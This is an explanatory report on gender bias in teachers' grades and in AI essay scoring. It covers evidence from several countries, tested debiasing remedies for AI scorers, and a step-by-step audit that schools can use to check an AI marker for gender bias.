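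A regression does the same subtraction and lets researchers account for other influences:

mark = α + β × girl + γ × teacher + δ × (girl × teacher)

"Girl" is 1 for girls and 0 for boys, and "teacher" is 1 for a teacher's grade and 0 for a blind mark. β is the girls' lead on the blind test, γ is how much higher boys' marks are from their own teacher than on the blind test, and δ is the estimated bias.

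The method works only if both marks measure the same abilities. If report cards give credit for homework and girls do more of it, δ will be positive even if every teacher is fair.

### Girls' advantage in France and Germany

Terrier also followed the French pupils to the end of middle school, by which time boys had fallen behind girls in mathematics. School heads knew little about the new arrivals when they formed classes, so it was largely luck whether a pupil got a teacher whose grades favoured girls. Terrier could therefore compare boys' and girls' progress under more and less biased teachers.

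The 2016 draft attributed 21 percent of boys' lost ground in mathematics to teachers' bias. The published article put it at 6 percent, according to extracts reprinted in Stewart-Williams's *Boys are falling behind*. By the draft's test scores, boys lost about 0.2 standard deviations relative to girls, so 6 percent of that loss is roughly 0.01 standard deviations. A summary of Terrier (2020) also gives a figure of 6 percent, but for how much higher girls' mathematics grades were than boys'.

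"Lost ground" is also slightly misleading. In the draft, boys progressed just as fast under more biased mathematics teachers, while girls progressed faster. Boys did worse under such teachers only in French. In the published article, girls also became more likely, relative to boys, to choose a science track in high school if their mathematics teacher's grades favoured girls, possibly because the generous grades encouraged them.

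Germany shows a wider pattern. Otten (2026), in *Gender Differences in Teacher Grading Across School Subjects*, compared ninth-graders' grades with their results on anonymous national tests, using between 31,590 and 49,548 students per subject. Teachers' grades favoured girls in all six subjects:

| Subject | Girls' lead on the blind test | Extra lead in teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.23 | 0.27 |
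| Mathematics | -0.16 | 0.24 |
| English | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Chemistry | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Physics | -0.02 | 0.10 |
| Biology | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The extra lead amounts to between 0.07 and 0.25 of a grade on Germany's six-grade scale. It was larger in the academic schools that prepare students for university. In mathematics, it was 0.46 standard deviations among teachers with less than two years' experience and 0.24 among the rest. Otten suggests that grading may become more standardised as teachers gain experience, although new and experienced teachers could differ in other ways.

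German grades include oral participation, which the tests don't measure. Otten therefore does not claim to separate bias from rewards for effort or good behaviour.

### Results that differ

Otten cites two Swedish studies that found either no bias or a bias against women. Hinnerich and colleagues (2011) found no gender bias in the grading of Swedish-language exams in high schools. Jansson and Tyrefors (2025) found that women's grades improved relative to men's after a university made its grading anonymous, which suggests that graders had marked women down when they could see the names.

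The university result deserves more weight than most results from a single setting, because anonymous grading should not change what the exam measures. Differences in homework or classroom behaviour therefore can't easily explain the result, whereas they could more easily explain gaps between report cards and national tests.

*Measuring systematic gaps in teacher judgement*, a 2025 working paper, uses a different method that doesn't need a separate test. It studies a setting where teachers had to grade students and also rank them within each grade. The paper compares students just above a grade boundary with those just below it, such as the lowest-ranked B and the highest-ranked C. If teachers placed the boundary without regard to who the students were, both sides should contain similar mixes of students. Instead, the results showed a bias in favour of girls from higher-income families.

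This method detects favouritism at the boundary, but it could miss a teacher who ranked girls too high throughout the class. The result also shows why an average for all girls can mislead, since richer and poorer girls may be treated differently.

### Bias or behaviour?

Chilean school records from 2011 to 2018 cover 2.8 million students and show who taught each class, which allows a closer look at the cause. Teachers' grades there also favoured girls by 0.08 to 0.20 standard deviations relative to an anonymous national test. But teachers who favoured girls in one class did not tend to favour them in others, as would be expected if the gap came from a fixed prejudice.

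In classes where girls had an unusually large advantage in mathematics, they tended to have one in Spanish too, even when different teachers taught the two subjects. This suggests that the gap depends largely on how the girls and boys in a class behave, and less on who teaches them.

Girls in Chile were more likely to say that they always did their homework and liked studying. The gap shrank by about a fifth after accounting for these answers, as well as attendance and repeated years. The gap disappeared only when the analysis also allowed effort to raise girls' grades more than boys'.

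That last step doesn't rule out bias among the teachers. If a boy and a girl put in the same effort and she gets more credit for it, the teacher may well be biased. But boys may overstate their effort in a survey, or girls may turn the same effort into better work. The Chilean data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Terrier's results seem to conflict with the behavioural explanation. The French schools recorded warnings, detentions and exclusions, and accounting for these barely changed the gap in mathematics. However, disciplinary records are a poor measure of effort, because a boy can stay out of detention without doing his homework.

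Holding behaviour constant can reverse the apparent bias. *Teachers' Perceptions of Students' Mathematics Proficiency May Exacerbate Early Gender Gaps* uses data on US children who were in kindergarten in 1998–99. Among children with the same test scores and the same ratings for behaviour and approach to learning, teachers rated boys as better at mathematics. On average, a girl got the same mathematics rating as a boy with the same test scores only if her teacher thought she worked harder and behaved better than him.

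Predicted grades in England show a similar reversal. Universities there make offers based partly on the A-level results that teachers expect students to get at 18. Leckie and Maragkou compared these predictions with the actual results in *Tracing the Origins of Gender Bias in Teacher Grades*, which covers more than 350,000 students. On average, teachers predicted grades for girls that were a tenth to a fifth of a grade higher than for boys who went on to get the same results, according to a University of Cambridge summary of the study.

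When the researchers also matched students on their earlier exam results, the girls' advantage fell by about 70 percent in subjects such as English literature. In science and mathematics, boys now had higher predictions than girls.

Some of the original gap may not have come from bias. It is reasonable to predict a higher grade for a student with a stronger record. If that student then has a bad day and gets a B, the prediction will look generous compared with the one for a weaker student who had a good day and also got a B. Girls more often have the stronger record, so their predictions would look generous more often.

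Teachers can favour girls on average and still underrate girls' ability in mathematics. The bias a study finds depends on which factors it holds constant.

### AI and human markers on the same work

XLNet's gap of 0.06 standard deviations is not comparable with the German teachers' gap of 0.24 in mathematics. XLNet's gap is in addition to any bias in the human scores for the same essays, whereas Otten compared a grade for half a year's work with the score on a single test.

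Averages also hide how much bias varies between teachers. Terrier found almost no average bias in French but large differences between classes. If every class used the same AI marker, a student's grades would depend less on which teacher they had. But any bias in the marker would affect students in every class that used it.

The randomised trials in political science classes allow a more direct comparison, because each answer was randomly assigned to the instructor or GPT-4 for grading. Heinrich and colleagues checked how closely the grade for one answer matched the student's performance on other questions. Test designers call this "discrimination", but it does not measure prejudice. GPT-4 and the instructors did not differ significantly overall, though GPT-4 did significantly better in one class and significantly worse in two.

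Students were about 2 percentage points more likely to call their feedback helpful if a person had graded at least one of their answers. The difference was 6 points among students with below-median admissions test scores.

None of this tests gender bias, since Heinrich and colleagues don't list gender among the student details. If they had recorded it, they could have compared women's lead over men in GPT-4's grades with women's lead in the instructors' grades. Random assignment would have removed the main weakness of the teacher studies, because GPT-4 and the instructors would have been marking the same kind of answer.

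Even so, the trials were too small to detect a modest bias. Instructors graded only about 370 answers. If half were by women, the comparison could reliably detect a difference only if it was at least about 0.3 standard deviations, as large as the gap in French mathematics grades.

In an experiment with more than 1,000 answers to six questions, BERT and GPT-3.5 models fine-tuned on both genders' work produced a smaller gap between girls' and boys' average scores than human markers did. This may not mean the models were less biased, because a scorer that moves every mark towards the middle, as Marker D did in the earlier example, also narrows the gap.

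The British company No More Marking has made much larger comparisons of AI and teachers. In its assessments, a judge reads two pieces of writing and picks the better one, and software combines many such decisions into scores. In early 2025, it ran a trial in which 5,251 pupils in their first year of secondary school wrote about improving the environment. The AI agreed with 81 percent of 3,640 human decisions, according to Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment trial*. Human judges had agreed with each other 87 percent of the time in the company's previous assessment of that year group.

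The gap has since narrowed. *The black box of AI assessment*, by Christodoulou and Wheadon, reports that the company's AI agrees with people on 82 to 83 percent of decisions about creative writing, while two people agree with each other on about 85 percent. The paper does not give separate figures for girls and boys.

Agreement rates can't show whether an AI marker has a gender bias. In the 2025 trial, the AI disagreed with about 690 human decisions. If the pieces were paired at random, about 345 of these decisions would have compared a girl's writing with a boy's. If the AI had preferred the girl's piece in 207 of them and the boy's in 138, the split would have been far too lopsided to be chance, but the agreement rate would still have been 81 percent.

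No More Marking could run this check if schools supplied the pupils' gender. But a lopsided result would not show whether the AI or the teachers were biased.

### People can mark blind too

Drawing on conversations with four teachers, Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool* lists "reducing bias" among the benefits of AI marking. Much of that benefit could come from marking work anonymously, which doesn't require AI.

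In an invented example, girls lead boys by 0.40 standard deviations when their own teachers mark their essays, by 0.20 when other teachers mark the same essays without names, and by 0.26 when an AI marker does. A company could truthfully advertise that its product removes 70 percent of the extra lead that teachers give girls, although blind marking by people would remove all of it.

Examiners who mark blind can still guess a student's gender, especially when the work is handwritten. No More Marking's *Can AI solve handwriting bias* quotes experienced examiners from a 2018 study by Ofqual, England's exams regulator. One said the writer of an anonymous script was "definitely a boy", and another agreed, pointing to the scruffy writing. Terrier notes that if examiners can guess gender and share teachers' biases, the blind test will be biased too, and the usual method of comparing teachers' marks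 with blind marks will underestimate teachers' bias.

No More Marking's AI avoids the handwriting problem by transcribing each script before judging it. The company then added a button that lets its human judges switch between the original script and the transcription. Judges who use the transcription avoid the problem too, though implicit cues remain in the text itself.

The company also argues that biases cancel out because judges see each piece of writing 20 times. Repetition can cancel out one judge's quirks, but not a preference most judges share, such as a liking for neat handwriting. Repeating an AI judgement would help even less with shared errors, since Christodoulou and Wheadon report that AI judges agree with each other more than people do.

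Anonymous marking can be easier with AI in an ordinary classroom. A teacher who has taught students all year will recognise some of their work even without names, and swapping essays with a colleague takes organisation. A chatbot starts each new conversation without that history, provided that the teacher leaves out the student's name and the product doesn't store information about students.

Anonymity also removes information that a school may want to count towards a grade. An AI marker that is given only the final essay can't reward a student for contributing to discussions or working hard on three drafts. If that makes girls' grades fall, the school has changed what it is grading and may not have removed any bias.

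### Learning from biased grades

An AI marker can also learn the bias it is supposed to remove. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, sets out where each kind of system could pick up bias:

| Type of AI marker | From human marks | From other training data |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer trained only on marked work | Yes | No |
| Language model fine-tuned on marked work | Yes | Yes |
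| General chatbot with no further training | No | Yes |

The "no" for chatbots holds only if the prompt contains no marked examples, unlike the prompts that Heinrich and colleagues used.

How much of teachers' bias an AI scorer learns depends on how that bias works. Suppose teachers add 0.27 standard deviations to every girl's mark because they know she is a girl, and a scorer is trained on those marks without seeing names. It can reproduce the bonus only if the essays reveal gender. The internal representations of the language model XLNet were enough to guess a writer's gender correctly about 60 percent of the time on most topics.

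With clues that weak, about 60 percent of girls' essays and 40 percent of boys' would look like a girl's. A scorer would learn to give each essay that looked like a girl's 60 percent of the bonus, and each of the others 40 percent. Girls would therefore receive 52 percent of the bonus on average and boys 48 percent, a gap of only 4 percent of the original bonus, or about 0.01 standard deviations.

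Teachers' bias toward a style of writing would carry over to an AI scorer much more fully than a bonus for being a girl. If teachers over-reward a careful, polite style that is more common among girls, the scorer can detect that style in every essay and learn to reward it just as much. Training on blind marks would remove the bonus for being a girl, but not the preference for this style if the blind markers shared it.

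## Which remedies have been tested, and how well they worked

No published test appears to show that any remedy removes gender bias from AI marks or comments. The best evidence is for methods that retrain the scoring model, but most of those tests measured bias against students writing in a second language, and schools can't retrain a commercial chatbot. The steps schools can take, such as removing names, are mostly sensible, but researchers have done little to test whether they reduce gender bias.

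| Remedy | Tested on student work? | Agreement with human markers | Gender measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on both girls' and boys' work | Yes | No significant change | Yes |
| Adding synthetic answers from a rare group | Yes | Almost unchanged | No |
| Contrastive training | Yes | Better | No |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Worse | No |
| Giving the scorer students' details | Yes | Worse | Yes |
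| Removing names and descriptions | Indirectly | Not measured | Yes, for comments |
| Telling the model to ignore gender | Only for writing style | Not measured | No |
| Giving scored examples | For accuracy only | Better for ChatGPT | No |
| Correcting scores by group | No | Unknown | No |
| Human review | Only how often teachers edit | Not measured | No |

### Balancing the training data

An obvious remedy for gender bias in a fine-tuned scorer is to train it on plenty of work by both girls and boys. Latif and colleagues tested this on high school students' written answers to six science questions, such as whether a falling weight that turns a paddle will warm the water around it. For each question, they fine-tuned separate versions of BERT and GPT-3.5 on boys' answers, girls' answers and a mixture of both.

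Scorers trained on answers from one gender were not significantly less accurate on a mixed set of test answers than those trained on answers from both. The other results were less clear-cut. In this table, the girls' lead is their average score minus the boys'. Human markers gave girls a lead of 0.096 points. A smaller equalized odds gap is fairer.

| Trained on | Girls' lead, BERT | Girls' lead, GPT-3.5 | Equalized odds gap, BERT | Equalized odds gap, GPT-3.5 |
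|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both genders | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.042 | 0.061 |
| Boys only | 0.074 | 0.121 | 0.107 | 0.076 |
| Girls only | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.074 |

According to the paper's abstract, scorers trained on both genders had a smaller gender gap than human markers, and scorers trained on a single gender had a larger one. The paper's figures mostly show the reverse. Both mixed-gender scorers gave girls a slightly larger lead than human markers did, though the difference wasn't significant, and three of the four single-gender scorers gave them a smaller lead. The study therefore doesn't support the claim, mentioned in the comparison with teachers, that mixed training narrowed the gap. Some of the differences the paper reports also don't match its own averages.

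Mixed training does give better results on equalized odds, but the mixed scorers were trained on about two to three times as many answers, which could explain their advantage. All six figures exceed the paper's limit of 0.01 for a fair model, but that limit is far too strict for tests of this size. If a fair scorer marked 85 percent of answers correctly, a test on 115 girls and 115 boys would typically show a gap of about 0.04 by chance.

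Balancing the number of essays by girls and boys in the training data may not achieve much, because most collections of school essays are already close to balanced. Girls wrote 52 percent of the PERSUADE essays that Yang and colleagues used. An XLNet model trained on the same corpus still scored girls slightly higher than boys who had received the same scores from human raters. Similarly, Gayed found a gap between students with different first languages that the mix of training essays could not explain.

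### Adding answers from a rare group

Balance matters more when one kind of student is rare. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses short answers from California's eighth-grade science test, scored 0, 1 or 2. English learners with top marks wrote less than 1 percent of them. Standard training minimises the average error over all answers, and errors on such a small group barely raise that average.

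Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the scientific content of top answers by fluent English speakers in the language patterns of real English learners' answers. A second model discarded results that did not read like a student's work. They then added 20 of these synthetic answers to about 1,400 real ones and trained BERT on the combined set.

Without the extra answers, BERT widened the gap in top marks between English learners and other students by an average of 1.2 percentage points compared with human marking. Adding synthetic answers reduced this to 0.7 points, while adding 20 real answers reduced it to 0.9. Copying existing answers made almost no difference, and paraphrasing them slightly widened the average gap. Accuracy stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of the original. On one of the five questions, the gap in top marks grew slightly with the synthetic answers.

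This approach is less promising for gender. Girls and boys are rarely scarce in school data, though girls might be scarce in data from an engineering course. A developer would also have to ask a model to rewrite a boy's answer the way a girl would write it, which could add a stereotype to the training data. The method also assumes that content and style are separate, which is more reasonable for a science answer than for an essay marked partly on its writing.

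Developers can also add training data by having an AI score more essays. *Cyborg Data* (2025) mixed human-scored and AI-scored essays and checked the results by gender and other traits. The AI gave lower marks than people on average, and the paper reports a negative bias for these traits, including gender. That probably reflects lower marks overall rather than a gap between girls and boys.

### Contrastive and adversarial training

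Another remedy changes what the scorer learns from the same essays. Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, trained a scorer on 30,778 essays from two collections, ASAP 2.0 and one written entirely by English learners. They converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Among essays that human markers had scored above 0.8, the standard scorer underrated second-language writers by 0.103 compared with native speakers, or about half a point on a six-point scale.

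Contrastive training works on the list of numbers into which the model converts each essay. It takes three essays at a time. The first might be by a native speaker with a score of 0.8, the second by a second-language writer with the same score, and the third by anyone with a clearly different score, such as 0.4. Training pulls the first two lists together and pushes the third away, using this penalty:

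penalty = max(0, distance to matched essay − distance to different essay + 1)

If the matched essay is 3 units away and the different one is 2.5 units away, the penalty is 1.5, and the software adjusts the model to reduce it. Once the distances reach 2 and 3.5, the penalty is zero. Fan and Yun built about 34,000 of these triplets, some starting from native speakers' essays and others from second-language writers' essays. They then trained a new final layer to turn the numbers into scores.

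Adversarial training uses a second model, which is trained to predict the writer's group from the scorer's internal numbers. The scorer is trained to mark accurately while making those predictions inaccurate.

| Training method | Gap for high-scoring essays | Reduction | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.103 | – | 0.728 |
| Second-language essays count more | 0.094 | 8.7% | 0.732 |
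| Contrastive, without matching scores | 0.081 | 21.4% | 0.739 |
| Adversarial | 0.071 | 31.1% | 0.701 |
| Contrastive, with matched scores | 0.062 | 39.9% | 0.756 |

Contrastive training with matched pairs was the only method that cut the gender gap by more than a third, and it also improved agreement with human markers. Adversarial training came fairly close on fairness but made the scorer less accurate. The essays that gained most from the contrastive method had unusually long, complex sentences, which the standard scorer may have counted as errors.

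Other researchers need to repeat the result, partly because Fan and Yun combined two collections that different markers had scored for different purposes. A score of 0.8 in one may not mean the same as 0.8 in the other. Part of the original gap could come from that mismatch, and the training could have taught the model to reconcile the two scales. The new scorer also gave everyone lower scores, by about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. Fan and Yun suggest correcting this by adjusting all its scores afterwards.

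It is unclear whether either method suits gender bias. Chance errors in the human scores could account for half or more of XLNet's small gender gap. Contrastive training would treat those scores as correct, so it could teach a scorer to reproduce their errors. Adversarial training, which makes a scorer discard information about gender, could also reduce its ability to recognise good writing, because girls' essays average higher marks.

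### Giving the scorer students' details

A scorer might be able to adjust for students' backgrounds if it were told about them. Ch'ng and Chua (2026) tested the simplest version of this idea in *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on ASAP 2.0 essays in two ways. In one, the input was the essay and its question. In the other, the student's gender, race, disability, family income and English learner status were added in front.

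The added details reduced quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between scores, from 0.727 to 0.656. They also made errors less even between groups of students. The original scorer passed 15 of 19 tests comparing its errors across groups, while the new one passed 12 and failed a gender test that the original had passed.

The gender result is weaker than "failed" suggests:

| | Girls' average | Boys' average | Girls' lead |
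|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 3.06 | 2.89 | 0.17 |
| Scorer without student details | 3.16 | 3.00 | 0.16 |
| Scorer with student details | 3.29 | 3.14 | 0.15 |

Scores rose by about 0.13 points for both girls and boys, so the girls' lead barely changed. The p-value for gender fell from 0.10 to 0.03. This crosses the usual threshold for significance, but the change is small, and Ch'ng and Chua did not adjust for running 19 tests. They also chose the training settings using only the version without student details, which may have disadvantaged the version that included them.

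Giving the scorer each student's gender would be a doubtful remedy even if accuracy had not fallen. If human graders mark boys down, a scorer given this information can copy that pattern more easily. It could also give two identical essays different marks because of the writers' genders.

According to Ch'ng and Chua, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier experiment in which they swapped personal names in training essays across ethnic groups, and they found no apparent effect on the scorers. This is mildly reassuring about names that students mention in their work, but the experiment did not test swaps across gender.

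### Removing names and descriptions

A school can withhold a student's name, pronouns and gender from the AI. No study described here tested this as a remedy in a real school, but experiments that add a gender label also show what happens without one. Tan and colleagues found that "female" and "male" labels moved the wording of comments in opposite directions. Leaving out the label removes that difference because the AI then gets the same prompt with every essay. This should not make scores less accurate, since a student's name has no bearing on the quality of the essay. The drawback is that the AI can't tailor its comments to the student.

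Removing names takes care because they can appear in the page header, the file name or an email pasted along with the essay. One assignment in Tan and colleagues' study asks for a letter to the principal, which would usually end with a signature. In a teacher's note, changing "she finds introductions hard" to "this student finds introductions hard" removes the gendered pronoun and keeps the useful information.

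Anonymizing an essay cannot remove implicit cues to the student's gender, because they are part of the work. Deleting "girls'" from an essay about playing on the girls' softball team changes what the student wrote, and the rest of the story may still suggest her gender. Young and Matthews cite research in which nine models could infer identity from the prose of résumés even after researchers removed identifying details. School essays seem to reveal less. Even so, three of the models that Du and colleagues tested reacted to gendered words in essays but not to a stated gender.

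Deleting names and pronouns also doesn't correct a scorer's bias toward length, which would favour girls if their essays tend to be longer. Having another AI rewrite all the essays in one neutral style would hide more clues to a student's gender, but the scorer would then be marking the other AI's writing.

### Telling the model to ignore gender

Adding "ignore the student's gender" to a prompt is easy, but none of the studies described here compares marks or comments with and without that instruction.

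The closest test on the kind of answers students write concerns writing style, not gender. Two models marked down slang and non-native phrasing despite instructions not to, and Jadhav and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override associations the models learned in training. Their experiment doesn't quite show that, because they never ran the same essays without the instruction, which may have reduced the penalties. It does show that telling a model to ignore style doesn't guarantee that it will.

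In the career plan experiment, Llama 3.3 still suggested some stereotypical jobs when told to ignore gender stereotypes. This experiment didn't include a prompt without that instruction for comparison either.

An instruction about gender could also increase bias if it reveals the student's gender to the model. "Ignore the fact that this student is a girl" is a worse prompt than one that never mentions gender. A researcher could test such an instruction by submitting the same essays labeled "female" and "male", with and without the instruction, and checking whether it reduces the difference in grades or feedback between the two labels.

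It is just as uncertain whether telling a model to disregard earlier work in the same conversation helps, and *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* leaves testing that instruction to future research. Grading each piece in a separate session prevents earlier work from influencing the grade.

### Giving scored examples

There is also reasonable evidence that showing a chatbot a few essays with their marks improves its accuracy. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), giving ChatGPT one low-scoring and one high-scoring example raised its correlation with a human marker from 0.36 to 0.65 on one task and from 0.28 to 0.50 on another. But when a Llama model was given a single example, its correlation with the same marker fell on the first task and rose slightly on the second.

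Better accuracy does not necessarily mean less bias. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) compared models' scoring errors by race and age when the models were given examples. Most models showed little difference on arguments and letters, but several had differences of up to 5 percent on commentaries and suggestions. The results do not cover gender, and they cannot show whether the examples helped without the same comparison for models given no examples. Yang and colleagues also included scored essays in their prompt, and GPT-4o's errors still differed by first language.

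Examples can pass on the marker's preferences, so it makes sense to choose ones in different styles, with marks that two teachers have agreed on without seeing names. But nobody seems to have tested this as a remedy for gender bias.

### Correcting scores by group

If a scorer scores girls 0.06 points too high, a company could subtract 0.06 from every girl's score. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) suggests a version of this with adjusted cut-off points as a next step, mainly out of concern for English learners, but does not report testing it.

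Suppose a scorer gives fractional scores and rounds them, so that 3.50 becomes a 4. After the correction, a girl would need 3.56 to get a 4. If a girl and a boy each wrote an essay that the scorer rated 3.53, the boy would get a 4 and the girl a 3. If scores were spread evenly between whole numbers, about six essays in every hundred would get a different mark depending on the writer's gender.

Subtracting 0.06 points from every girl's score closes the gap between the averages, but it makes the score depend on gender. The scorer would now fail an identity swap, in which only the student's stated gender is changed. The subtraction also penalises girls whose essays never benefited from the bias. If the scorer over-rewards length, for example, a girl who wrote a short essay would lose 0.06 points, while a boy who padded his would keep the extra points. There is no obvious correction for a student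 who is neither a girl nor a boy.

The best argument for group correction is that leaving a proven bias in place also treats students unequally. This requires strong evidence of bias, and a gap of this size could come largely from chance variation in the human scores. Fixing the cause, such as an excessive reward for length, is better because the same rule then applies to everyone. Group correction is easier to defend when a district only wants to compare girls' and boys' averages, because the district can adjust those without changing any student's mark.

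### Human review

Most guidance on AI marking recommends that a teacher check the output, and teachers often say they do. One engineering teacher quoted in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) compares the AI to a new teaching assistant but adds, "I still review and make final grading decisions."

Records of what teachers do with AI feedback are less encouraging. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,349 AI comments that 117 teachers handled on Tutoria, a feedback platform. The comments were on students' short answers, many from chemistry and computer science classes in Brazil. The teacher first labelled an answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. GPT-4 or DeepSeek-V3 then drafted a comment, which the teacher could send, edit or replace.

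Teachers sent 78 percent of the comments unchanged. About half of the teachers never edited a comment, while the most active tenth edited roughly two-thirds or more. When teachers edited a comment, they usually shortened it, from 48 words to 41 on average, and often replaced an explanation with a simpler correction.

The study shows that requiring a teacher to approve every comment will often leave the AI's wording unchanged. Teachers may still have read the comments they didn't edit, and many of the drafts may have been fine, especially since the teacher had already told the model whether the answer was right. The study didn't look at gender, so it can't show whether teachers remove bias or add some of their own.

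Even a careful teacher would probably miss the kind of difference that Tan and colleagues found. That difference was two words in 200, which is less than half a word in a Tutoria comment of average length (43 words). Borchers and colleagues also trained software to predict which comments teachers would edit, with modest success. Such software could save reviewers time, but it would flag the problems that teachers already notice.

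Human review could work better if teachers scored essays before seeing the AI's scores. People tend to rely too much on a computer's answer once they have seen it, which researchers call automation bias. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) suggests withholding the AI's decision until the end. Doing this for every essay would use up the time the AI was supposed to save, but a teacher could do it for a random one in five. To check the AI's comments, a reviewer could read 20 written to girls and 20 written to boys together and look for patterns.

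### An audit that a school could run

A school can test its own setup with an identity swap. A teacher could do a small version by hand, but a useful test needs someone who can write a short program to send the prompts, or a company willing to run the test.

1. Write down the exact product, prompt and rubric that teachers will use, and decide in advance what difference would matter, such as 0.1 points on a six-point scale.
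2. Collect 100 old essays from several assignments, with a wide range of marks. Check that school rules allow their use, and remove names and other identifying details.
3. Prepare three versions of the prompt that differ only in one sentence: "The student is female", "The student is male", or no such sentence.
4. Run every essay three times with each version, in random order and with a new conversation each time. That makes 900 runs.
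5. Subtract each essay's average "male" score from its average "female" score, then average the results over all the essays. The three repeat runs show how much scores vary when nothing has changed.
6. Repeat a smaller set with a differently worded prompt, and run the whole audit again when the company changes the model.

The second wording matters because a prompt can fail in ways that a single test won't reveal. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two computer science exams, found a case where an AI grader began marking students far too low. It warns against relying on the accuracy of one prompt, and recommends reporting whether marks are too high or too low, and by how much.

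The number of essays determines how small a bias the audit can find. This table assumes that two scores for the same essay typically differ by half a point by chance. It gives the smallest effect that the audit would have a four in five chance of detecting, in points:

| Essays | One run per label | Three runs per label |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
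| 600 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Running the same essays again helps almost as much as adding essays if the label affects every essay equally, but adding essays is better if the label affects only some, such as those about sport. Finding no difference across 20 essays would rule out only a large bias.

Comments need a different measure. Two teachers who can't see the labels could list the main faults in each essay, then count how many of them each comment addresses and how many usable suggestions it makes. If the number of faults addressed typically differs by one between two runs, 100 essays with one run per label could be enough to detect an average difference of about 0.3 faults. Comparing individual words takes more essays. When Tan and colleagues tried different sample sizes, about 90 percent of their top 20 words were statistically significant with 300 essays, and all 20 were significant with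 600.

This audit would not catch a matched score gap that isn't caused by labels. Detecting a gap of 0.06 points takes thousands of human-scored essays from each gender, more than almost any school has. Schools should ask the company for the results of such a test, broken down by gender, for the model version they will use.
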